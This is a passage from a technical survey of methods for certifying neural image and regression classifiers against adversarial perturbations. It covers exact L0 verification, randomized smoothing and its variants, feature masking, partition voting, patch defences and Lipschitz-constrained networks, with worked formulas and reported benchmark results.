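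CoVerD, an exact verifier that works this way, originally allowed all the pixels in a block to change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the top-t bound, which allows only t of the pixels to change, and CoVerD could then verify larger blocks. It became 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.2.

### Choosing where to start branching

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way to divide the problem. Its verifier can begin with all the attacks on five pixels together. If the top-t bound fails, the verifier creates 784 smaller problems, one for each pixel. The problem for pixel v covers every attack that changes v and up to four others. If the bound fails there too, the verifier fixes a second pixel, and so on.

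A proof for one pixel eliminates every larger set that contains that pixel. If FocusBranch proves 700 of the 784 problems at the first step, any successful attack must use only the remaining 84 pixels, which reduces the number of five-pixel sets from 2.4 trillion to 31 million. This works well if most pixels have little influence, and it doesn't require choosing those pixels in advance.

Each subproblem consists of a focus set and a level l, and allows at most 5 − l changed pixels outside the focus set. Level 0 covers the whole L0 set. At level 5, all the changed pixels lie in the focus set, as in CoVerD. At the levels in between, FocusBranch can shrink a large focus set with a covering design until it has l pixels, and then add pixels one at a time. If it still has no proof when all five pixels are fixed, it solves a mixed-integer program for them.

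The best level to start from depends on the network and the image. FocusBranch tries random subproblems at every level and records how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes. It then estimates the total time for each starting level and picks the fastest.

Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks with a limit of 30 minutes per image on four GPUs (an hour for the largest network). They first ran an attack and left out the images on which it succeeded. The times in the table are averages over solved images for the smallest network, which has 384 neurons.

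| Pixels the attacker may change | Sets of pixels | Solved by FocusBranch | Solved by CoVerD with the top-t bound | FocusBranch's time, smallest network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 80 million | 952 of 954 | 950 | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 16 billion | 839 of 849 | 782 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 641 of 740 | 375 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 367 of 646 | 131 | 54 seconds |

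(The set counts are for 784 pixels. Five of the three-pixel problems use CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024.)

The original CoVerD solved 100 of the 740 five-pixel problems. On the problems it solved, FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones.

Selecting the starting level accounts for only part of the improvement. On one fully connected network, FocusBranch solved 61 of 70 five-pixel problems when it selected the starting level, 56 when it always started at level 5, and 49 when it always started at level 0. On convolutional networks it nearly always started at level 5, and its advantage came mainly from processing many subproblems at once on the GPU.

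Many of the fully connected networks were adversarially trained against L0 attacks, which may have made them easier to certify. On the largest network, which had about 35,000 neurons, FocusBranch certified eight of nine images against three-pixel attacks, taking 13 minutes each on average. On the CIFAR-10 network, it certified four of five images.

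## Certifying with random noise or random masking

Exact verification is already slow on networks with tens of thousands of neurons, and most image classifiers in use are far larger. Randomized smoothing works at any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the input and counts the answers. These runs can't rule out rare inputs that change the network's answer. Smoothing therefore replaces the network with a new model that returns the majority answer over the altered copies, because inputs too rare to appear among the copies can't change the majority.

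### From votes to a radius

The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every feature. Certification then takes four steps.

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and call the most common answer A.
2. Classify a large fresh batch, perhaps 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit p on the true probability of A, at a confidence level such as 99.9%.
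4. If p is above 1/2, the majority answer is A for every L2 change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Suppose σ is 0.25 and A gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The lower limit p is then 0.990, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If q is a separate upper limit on the runner-up's probability, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

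Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019 by finding the base model that would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the input by R. Among all models that answer A with probability p, the worst one splits the input space with a plane perpendicular to the attack and answers A wherever the noise along the attack's direction is below σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, A's share of the votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which stays above half as long as R is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

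The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so whoever deploys it has to take a vote for every answer. The original network may still have adversarial examples well within the certified radius. The certificate can also be false if the random sample was unrepresentative. At 99.9% confidence, the expected number of false certificates in 10,000 images is at most ten.

Sampling also limits the radius, as Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) discuss. Even if all 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. A hundred times as many samples would raise the maximum to 4.8σ. Increasing σ takes less computation, but more noise makes the smoothed model less accurate.

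### Why the radius shrinks in high dimension

The L2 radius doesn't depend on the number of features, n. But an attacker who moves every feature by r makes an L2 change of r√n, so the L∞ radius is the L2 radius divided by √n. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute changes, and for p above 2 the divisor is n^(1/2 − 1/p). The table continues the example with σ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.99.

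| Norm | MNIST (784 features) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | ImageNet (150,528) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| L4 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| L∞ | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0015 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the last entry is less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied all noise drawn independently for each feature from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They proved that the largest radius certifiable from the class probabilities shrinks at the same rate as with Gaussian noise, n^−(1/2 − 1/p). At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their limit is about three times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise does worse. If each feature gets a random number between −b and b, the L∞ radius is below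 2b/n, regardless of the votes.

Their proof uses a model that adds up all the features and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√n because the random numbers mostly cancel. An attacker who raises every feature by ε raises the sum by εn, so an ε of a few times σ/√n is enough to change the majority answer. This model has a flat influence profile. A certificate that uses only the votes has to allow for a model like this, even if the actual network depends on only three pixels.

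If a network provably ignores all but k features, so does the smoothed model, and √k replaces √n in the formula for the L∞ radius. With ten features, the radius in the example would be 0.18, regardless of the number of pixels. If the features' influence decays without reaching zero, matching the noise to that decay can give a similar benefit.

### More noise on the features that matter less

Suppose feature i gets noise with standard deviation sᵢ. Dividing each feature by its sᵢ gives a problem in which all the noise has standard deviation 1, so the certified set is a ball. Undoing the division stretches the ball into an ellipsoid:

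√((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δₙ/sₙ)²) ≤ ½ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, derive this by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1 per unit of the distance on the left. Smoothing therefore bounds each feature's influence by 1/sᵢ, without the need to inspect the model's weights.

Suppose the noise has scale 0.1 on one feature and 1 on a second, and the class probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The right-hand side is then ½ × (2.33 + 2.33) = 2.33. The certificate covers changes of up to 0.23 in the first feature alone, or up to 2.3 in the second alone. With the same class probabilities, noise of 0.1 on both features would certify only a disc of radius 0.23. For an L∞ attack, the certified radius is 2.33/√(1/0.1² + 1/1²) = 0.23 with unequal noise and 0.16 with equal noise.

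The gap grows with the number of features. With noise of 0.1 on one feature and 1 on the other 99, the L∞ radius is 0.165, compared with 0.023 when the noise is 0.1 on all 100.

More noise on a feature lengthens the certified set in that direction, but it can also lose votes. We can see how much noise a model can tolerate by considering a linear margin M with influences Lᵢ = i⁻ᵃ and giving feature i a noise scale of s·iᵇ. Two sums must stay bounded as features are added.

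- The L∞ radius is Φ⁻¹(p)/√(Σ 1/sᵢ²). The sum is (1/s²) × Σ i^(−2b), which stays bounded if 2b > 1. The certificate is then free of the dimension, so b has to exceed 1/2.
- The noise shifts the margin by a normal random number with variance Σ Lᵢ²sᵢ² = s² × Σ i^(2b − 2a). This stays bounded if 2a − 2b > 1, so the margin survives the noise if b is below a − 1/2.

A b between 1/2 and a − 1/2 exists only if a exceeds 1, which is also the threshold for the deterministic sum of influences to stay bounded.

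This is no coincidence. For a linear margin, the smoothed model gives the original answer with probability Φ(M/√(Σ Lᵢ²sᵢ²)), so the L∞ radius is

M / (√(Σ Lᵢ²sᵢ²) × √(Σ 1/sᵢ²)).

The denominator is at least L₁ + … + Lₙ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the radius is at most M/(L₁ + … + Lₙ). Adding up the influence bounds certifies this same maximum. The two radii are equal when sᵢ is proportional to 1/√Lᵢ, which means b = a/2, halfway between the two limits.

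For the profiles with 10,000 features and a margin of 0.5, the L∞ radii are as follows, leaving out sampling error.

| Influence profile | Equal noise | Best unequal noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i⁻² | 0.0048 | 0.30 |
| 1/i | 0.0039 | 0.051 |
| flat | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

Equal noise gives the first and last models the same radius, although one has 2.5 effective features and the other has 10,000.

For a linear margin, smoothing can't beat simple addition, but it also works for networks whose influence bounds nobody can compute tightly. If you choose the scales badly, the certificate remains valid, as with a bad ranking of features, but you lose votes or get a smaller radius. The noise also grows steeply. With b = 1 and a scale of 0.2 on the first feature, the last of 10,000 features gets a scale of 2,000. If that feature's values lie between 0 and 1, this much noise effectively erases it, so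 the base network has to work without it.

### Choosing the noise separately for each image

The important pixels in photographs differ from image to image, so ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, chooses the noise scales separately for each input. It maximises the volume of the ellipsoid while requiring it to contain the largest ball that equal noise can certify. The table shows their 2021 results for networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least the given L2 radius. For ANCER, the radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

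| Noise | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2 | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal, the same for all images | 51% | 56% | 19% | 1.6 s / 110 s |
| equal, chosen for each image | 62% | 59% | 24% | 1.8 s / 136 s |
| unequal, chosen for each image (ANCER) | 77% | 70% | 42% | 2.7 s / 147 s |

(The times are for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on one GPU.)

The radius formula assumes that the attacked image gets the same noise as the original, but a method that chooses noise for each image might choose different noise for the attacked one. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how much the noise level may vary between nearby inputs when all features share the same level. If the vote for A is 99.9%, a CIFAR-10 input whose noise level is less than 0.953 times that of the original can't be certified from the original, however close it is. For ImageNet the limit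 is 0.994.

The limits are so tight because high-dimensional noise has an almost constant length. With 3,072 features and σ = 0.5, the length is 27.7, give or take 0.35. With σ = 0.475, it is about 26.3. Suppose a base model outputs A when the noisy copy is more than 27 away from x, and B otherwise. Even without an attack, it would output A about 98% of the time at σ = 0.5 and B about 98% of the time at σ = 0.475.

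Eiras and colleagues deal with this by storing the certified regions of all earlier inputs. In their reported results, the model abstains whenever two regions overlap. The time per answer grows with the number of stored inputs, and an answer can depend on which inputs came before. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, object that this makes it unclear which classifier the certificate applies to. They also point out that the certificates are mathematically invalid without the stored regions.

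Using one set of unequal noise scales for every input avoids the problem. This should suit a loan model in which the same few columns matter for every applicant. It suits photographs less well, and Eiras and colleagues warn that fixed scales can do much worse than equal noise on some inputs.

### Noise in fewer directions

Projected smoothing, the method of Pfrommer and colleagues, removes most of the directions in which an attacker can change an image. It computes the principal components of the training images, keeps the first few hundred, and projects every input onto them. Then it adds noise to the resulting coordinates, rebuilds an image from them and classifies it.

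The columns of the matrix U are the retained directions. If the vote certifies a radius R in the smaller space, the answer stays the same for every change δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R. These changes form a cylinder that is bounded along the retained directions but unbounded perpendicular to them, because the projection removes the perpendicular part of δ.

Ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes in the deleted directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only the lowest-variance components, which contribute almost nothing to its accuracy. When these attacks were allowed to change each colour value about four times as much as unrestricted attacks, they succeeded about as often.

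| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 median certified volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN median certified volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER without stored regions | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

(SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Projected smoothing kept 450 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The ANCER volumes are overestimates because the certificates are invalid in this form.)

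The volumes make the improvement look larger than it is, because a factor of 10¹²⁰² over 3,072 dimensions is about 2.5 per dimension. The radii along the retained directions were similar to those of standard smoothing, so an L2 attacker who stays within those directions does not need a larger change than before.

Projection also doesn't remove the dimension barrier for L∞ attacks. In photographs, the leading component is usually close to overall brightness. Raising all 3,072 values by r moves the image by about 55r in that direction, so the L∞ radius is still roughly the L2 radius divided by √n.

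Testing whether a particular change lies in the cylinder takes one matrix multiplication. Computing the volume took another 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and for ImageNet the computation didn't fit in memory.

### Models whose outputs depend mostly on nearby inputs

Some models make many predictions at once. A segmentation model, for example, labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. Each label may in principle depend on the whole image but be influenced mostly by the pixels around it. For each region of the output, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds noise to the input that is weak near that region and strong far from it. A given region's noise pattern is the same for every image, which avoids the problem with choosing noise for each image.

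This also lets them prove a limit on how many labels an attacker can change at once. Suppose a picture has one feature on the left and one on the right, and a label for each side. For the left label, the noise scales are 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, and for the right label they are reversed. If both labels get 99% of the votes, changing either one takes an L2 change of at least 0.23. Changing both takes at least 0.33, because the attacker must split the change between the two sides. An attacker limited to an L2 change of 0.3 might therefore flip either label but can't flip both. For real images, Schuchardt and colleagues use a linear program to find the worst way to divide the allowed change.

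They tested the method on 100 photographs, dividing each into 15 regions. They measured accuracy by the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. With 10,240 samples per output pixel, one setting of equal noise gave an overlap of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24. Localized noise could reach a radius of 0.25 with an overlap about six percentage points higher. In another setting, the linear program increased the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15.

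However, using 15 noise patterns takes 15 times as many runs of the network. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave equal noise the same total number of runs, equal noise was better over most of the range. Localized noise kept an advantage only for some of the most accurate models.

The results were better on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where the model assigns a topic to each paper. The attacker could add or delete words in the papers' descriptions. Each method used 500,000 samples, so localized smoothing had only 100,000 for each of its five clusters of papers. It still gave higher accuracy and larger certified radii, particularly against deletions, and in some cases raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points. A citation graph is a better guide to which papers are likely to matter for each answer than distance is to which pixels matter in a photograph.

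### Measuring slopes as well as votes

A vote count says little about how the smoothed model behaves near the input, so extra measurements can give a larger radius. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, do this for models that output a number, such as a steering angle. The smoothed output is the average over noisy copies, and the certificate guarantees that it stays within a tolerance ε. If the outputs on the noisy copies have variance at most C, the radius is

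σ × √(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and C = 1, this is 0.24. Zhang and Frank also estimate G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient. The output can then shift by at most

√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

for an L2 change of size R. If G is 0, the radius in the example rises to 0.40. On a task that involves predicting how far an MNIST digit has been rotated, they report considerably larger radii than the best earlier method.

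The improvement doesn't yet help with L∞ attacks on models that depend on few features. The formula uses only the length of the gradient, so a gradient concentrated on one pixel gives the same radius as an equally long one spread over all of them. Zhang and Frank used the length because estimating the slope for each pixel would take far too many samples.

### Hiding features from the model

Adding random noise works well against attacks that change many features slightly, but hiding features at random works better when an attacker can change a few features by any amount. Levine and Feizi introduced a method of this kind, randomized ablation, in 2020. Each vote is the model's prediction on a copy of the image that shows only k random pixels.

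If the attacker changes m pixels, only the copies that show at least one of them can vote differently. Out of n pixels, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels. The answer is certified if its share of the votes exceeds 1/2 + Δ. For MNIST's 784 pixels, this gives the following figures.

| Pixels shown in each copy | Votes needed to certify against five changed pixels | Most changed pixels that any vote can certify |
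| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 56.2% | 52 |
| 45 | 75.6% | 11 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 5 |

One vote count covers every possible choice of five pixels, so this method avoids the search through trillions of pixel sets that deterministic L0 verification requires. But it is hard to get enough votes from a model that receives so few pixels. When Carter and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on random 5% subsets of the pixels, accuracy was only about 50%.

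Masking works best when many parts of the input support the same answer. If the answer depends on one pixel, copies that show 45 of the 784 pixels include it only 6% of the time, and the other copies lack the information needed to determine the answer. So concentrated influence, which helps against L∞ attacks, makes a masking certificate harder to obtain. Showing the important pixel more often wouldn't solve this, because the attacker would change that pixel.

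### Multiplicative smoothing

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses masking to check explanations. An explanation is a set of features that is enough for the model to give its original answer when all other features are hidden. It is stable if revealing more of the original features never changes that answer. Stability is a weaker requirement than verification, which also requires the answer to stay the same when the hidden features take other values.

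Their method keeps each feature with probability λ and averages the model's class probabilities over the masks. Revealing or hiding one feature makes a difference only in the masks that would keep it, so it changes each average by at most λ. If the leading class has an average of g₁ and the next has g₂, the answer holds for up to

(g₁ − g₂)/(2λ)

added features. The same argument covers changes to a feature's value, so λ is an influence bound for every feature, with no need to examine the weights. Gaussian noise on the mask wouldn't have this effect, because hidden features would show through faintly.

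The features don't have to be hidden independently. For λ = 1/4, you can divide the features into four groups and use four masks, each showing one group. Every feature appears in exactly one mask, so changing it affects one quarter of the average. Four runs of the model give the exact average, so the certificate holds with certainty.

The guarantee is small, though. Since g₁ − g₂ is at most 1, it covers at most two added features when λ = 1/4, and covering ten would require hiding 95% of the features.

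### When "no change" becomes "few changes"

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give up worst-case guarantees to get useful guarantees for much larger changes. They define the stability rate as the share of all ways of adding at most r features that leave the model's answer unchanged. They estimate it by adding random sets of features and counting how often the answer stays the same. This needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the original model.

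The number of samples depends only on the precision and confidence you want. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 samples. If 688 samples in a row leave the answer unchanged, you can conclude with the same confidence that at most 1% of the possible additions change it. Jin and colleagues tested this on tweets and on images cut into 196 patches, and got informative rates at sizes where multiplicative smoothing certifies nothing.

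But 1% of the possible additions can be a very large number. Suppose an explanation shows 49 of the 196 patches. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to reveal up to ten of the other 147, so the guarantee allows ten trillion of them to change the answer. If one particular patch always changed the answer, it would appear in almost 7% of the random additions, and the test would almost certainly detect it. If it took three particular patches together, only about one addition in 4,400 would include all three. There is about an 86% chance that none of the 688 samples would include them all, but an attacker who knew the three patches could change the answer every time.

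Such cases are easy to find. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches selected by LIME, a popular explanation method, but predicts "coral reef" when three more patches are visible.

A stability rate is therefore an average influence with a confidence level. You can use it to tell which of two explanations is less fragile when features are added at random.

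Light masking can weaken such combinations. Jin and colleagues write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, where a term counts only if its whole group is visible. Keeping each feature with probability λ multiplies the term for a group of size t by λᵗ. With λ = 1/2, a three-patch term shrinks to an eighth of its size and a one-patch term to half. In their experiments, hiding up to half of the features usually raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the other networks, probably because their training already includes random masking.

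## Building a model in which few features matter

If a trained model depends on too many features, the simplest remedy is to choose a few of them and retrain on only those. The new model's output doesn't depend on the other features at all, so its tail is empty. This may reduce accuracy only slightly for a loan model with 40 columns, but it usually reduces accuracy a lot for photographs, because the pixels that matter differ from image to image. Other designs keep the whole input and limit each feature's effect on the output.

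Pruning, which deletes weights from a network, isn't enough to make the network depend on only a few input features. If you delete 90% of the weights into a first layer of 100 neurons, each pixel still connects to about ten of them. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) write that compression often makes networks less robust, partly because it discards essential features. They train the full network and its compressed versions together so that all of them stay certifiable, but this doesn't reduce the number of input features the network uses.

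### Voting over disjoint blocks

You can divide the features into blocks that don't overlap, train a small model on each block, and predict the class that gets the most votes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces this method as feature partition aggregation. Changing one feature affects only the model trained on its block, so it changes at most one vote.

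Suppose 50 submodels cast 38 votes for class A, 9 for class B and 3 for other classes. By changing one feature, an attacker can at most move one vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two. After 14 such changes, A still leads 24 to 23, but a fifteenth could put B ahead. The answer is therefore certified against changes of any size to any 14 features. In general, a lead of g votes certifies the answer against changes to (g − 1)/2 features, rounded down.

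This certificate takes 50 runs of small models and holds with certainty. An exact L0 verifier would have to account for about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 14 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

The certificate also covers tampering with feature values in the training data. If a lender buys one column from a supplier who corrupts it, both in the training data and in new applications, the corruption affects only one submodel. But all the submodels learn from the same labels, so an attacker who changes labels could affect every vote.

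A run-off can give a larger certificate. The two leading classes go to a second round, where each submodel votes for the one it ranks higher. If the three remaining submodels rank A above B, A wins the second round by 41 to 9. This could raise the certificate to 15 features, provided the attacker can't do better by changing which classes reach the second round. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) gives an example with four submodels in which ordinary voting certifies no changed features and a run-off certifies one.

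Voting caps each feature's influence at one vote but doesn't concentrate influence on a few features. An L∞ attacker, who changes every feature slightly, might therefore alter all 50 votes. But each submodel takes only 15 or 16 of the 784 pixels as input, so an exact verifier could check each one separately. If the verifier proves that 26 votes for A can't change, A wins whatever the other submodels do.

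Accuracy falls because each submodel receives only 2% of the input, even less than the random 5% subsets on which Carter and colleagues' networks did poorly. Voting can average out the submodels' separate errors, but it can't recover information that lies in a combination of features from different blocks. For example, if the correct answer is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, and the bits are in different blocks, every submodel does no better than chance. If only one column carries any information, the same is true of 49 of the 50 submodels. Using fewer blocks makes the submodels more accurate but lowers the largest possible certificate, which is just under half the number of blocks.

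The best way to divide an image depends on the attack. A 28-by-28 image can be split among 49 submodels, with 16 pixels each. If each submodel gets a 4-by-4 square, a 5-by-5 sticker overlaps at most four squares and so changes at most four votes. If each submodel gets every seventh pixel in both directions, its input is a coarse version of the whole digit, which probably makes it more accurate. But the same sticker then affects the inputs of 25 submodels, which is enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

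### Image networks that see small windows

Stickers like this are called adversarial patches. The attacker can place a small square anywhere in the image and give its pixels any values. In an ordinary deep network, neurons in the last layers respond to most of the image, so one patch can affect nearly all of them. Some defences give each of these neurons a small receptive field, which is the part of the image it responds to.

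Suppose a network reads a 224-by-224 image through 17-by-17 windows spaced 8 pixels apart. There are 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and a 22-by-22 patch, about 1% of the image, overlaps at most 25 of them. A single enormous score could still dominate the average, so the network clips every score to between 0 and 1. Each affected window can then shift the difference between two classes by at most 2, so the patch cannot change the prediction if the predicted class's total score exceeds every other class's by more than 50.

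In 2021, Han, Xu and colleagues, in *ScaleCert*, compared defences of this kind on ImageNet with patches covering 1% of the image.

| Defence | What the certificate promises | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derandomized smoothing (votes from parts of the image) | correct answer | 20.5% |
| Clipped BagNet (small windows) | correct answer | 21.9% |
| PatchGuard with derandomized smoothing | correct answer | 22.5% |
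| PatchGuard with BagNet | correct answer | 32.3% |
| PatchGuard++ | correct answer or an alarm | 36.3% |
| ScaleCert | correct answer or an alarm | 60.4% |

For comparison, a standard ResNet-50 classifies 76% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. Small windows lose information because many of them show only a patch of fur or sky, and the network can't use the way the parts fit together. (Newer defences may do better than these 2021 figures.)

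ScaleCert leaves the windows unrestricted and keeps only the most active neurons in an early layer, so only the parts of the image that feed those neurons can affect the answer. It then slides a mask slightly larger than the patch over these parts, classifies the image again at each position, and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. Suppose the unaltered image is classified correctly at every position. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask position hides it completely, and the answer there is still correct. So either every answer is correct, or the answers disagree and raise the alarm.

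An attacker can still trigger alarms at will, so this certificate is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to them. The attacker can also target the neurons that ScaleCert keeps. It keeps the most active ones, so a high-contrast patch can activate many of them and displace neurons that respond to the rest of the image. In about 75% of patched images, the 200 most active neurons formed a single cluster, while in most ordinary images they formed several. When Han and colleagues optimised patches to cause less activity, their detector's success rate fell to 82%, but those patches fooled the unprotected network only 8% of the time.

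### Sparse projections

Projecting an image onto a few hundred principal components reduces the number of directions, but each component usually mixes all the pixels. Sparse principal component analysis also limits how many pixels each component uses. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) studies how this limit affects certificates.

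Let the rows of W be the components, so that an image x becomes the shorter vector Wx. A linear classifier with weights u on the components has the margin

M(x) = uᵀWx + b.

This is linear in the pixels, and the influence of pixel i is the absolute value of the i-th entry of Wᵀu. Write ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for the sum of these influences. Since the loss formulas are exact for linear margins, the answer holds over an L∞ set of radius ε exactly when

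M(x) > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁.

For an L2 set, the square root of the sum of squares replaces the sum. With more than two classes, you check each rival class separately, using the difference between the two classes' weight vectors as u.

Take a classifier that uses one component of length 1, with equal weights on its pixels, and suppose the margin is 1.

| | All 784 pixels | 39 pixels (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
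| Influence of each pixel used | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| L∞ radius | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| L2 radius | 1 | 1 |
| Pixels the attacker must change by 1 | 28 | 7 |

The sparse component gives an L∞ radius 4.5 times as large, but an attacker who targets its pixels needs to change only a quarter as many.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity increases both the L∞ and the L2 radius by shrinking the entries of W. But they define components to have length 1, so the L2 radius doesn't change in this example. The L∞ advantage can disappear when there are many components. If twenty components with equal weights use 39 pixels each and share none, they cover 780 pixels, and the L∞ radius is back to 0.036. The certificate depends on how many pixels the classifier uses in total and how unevenly it uses them.

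In the experiments, a small ReLU network took 100 to 200 components as input. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels, so an average pixel appeared in five to ten components. When a single-step attack changed pixels by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under PGD. Sparse components also did better when the network had to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 images.

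Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same for both kinds of component, so sparsity itself barely reduced it. The advantage was smaller against an attack that used only the model's outputs. The results under attack cover only particular attacks, and the exact certificate doesn't apply because the network after the projection isn't linear.

Both kinds of component analysis choose directions by how much the images vary along them, without using the labels. A small mark that determines the class but contributes little to the total variation may therefore drop out. Keeping more components reduces this risk, but in the experiments it also made the classifiers slightly less robust.

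### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

You can also limit a network's slopes during training instead of bounding them afterwards. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. An L2 change of size R then lowers the margin by at most √2·R, so the margin divided by √2 is a certified radius, which takes one run of the network to compute.

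Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce the limit in their review of ten years of such networks:

- Add a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. This usually leaves the matrix only close to orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
- Compute each weight matrix by a formula that always gives an allowed one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
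- Start with orthogonal matrices and use training steps that keep them orthogonal.

They decline to rank these methods, because the best choice depends on the architecture, the desired radius, and the available memory and computing power.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't guarantee useful certificates, since the margins may be tiny. The training loss therefore has to penalise every image whose margin is below √2 times the desired radius. Aiming for larger radii lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies tokens by each other, so its slopes grow with the size of the input.

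A network can satisfy an L2 limit and still depend on many features. For example, a network with a slope of 1/28 along each of 784 pixels satisfies an L2 limit of 1, but an L∞ attack can change its output 28 times as much as an L2 attack of the same size. For L∞ attacks, you can instead require the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron to add up to at most 1. Then, if every feature changes by at most r, every neuron also changes by at most r, regardless of the number of features.

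But this requirement makes it impossible to represent some simple functions robustly, such as the AND of 30 bits. A neuron that averages the bits outputs 1 at the all-ones input and 29/30 if one bit is 0. With the threshold halfway between them, an attacker can change the answer at the all-ones input by lowering every feature by just over 1/60. The minimum of the 30 features satisfies the same Lipschitz limit, but outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With a threshold of 1/2, its certified radius is 1/2.

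*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding layers or neurons to a standard network doesn't solve this. The result covers every non-constant function that depends only on how many of its d input bits are 1, including AND, OR and parity. For each such function, there is a set of inputs on which no standard network with the L∞ limit can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible. For 784 features, 1/(2d) is about 0.0006.

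The solution is to use neurons that sort their inputs or output the largest one. Networks that sort only pairs of values need more than ten layers to approximate the maximum of 784 features. Another design uses neurons that compute the largest distance |xᵢ − wᵢ| between an input and its weight, and two layers of these neurons can represent any Boolean function.

Zhang and colleagues combine both ideas in SortNet. Each of its neurons shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and adds them up with decreasing weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a neuron's effective number of inputs is about 3 at any given point. The inputs that matter most change from point to point, so the whole network may still use every pixel.

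| Images | L∞ radius | Certified accuracy of SortNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.4% |
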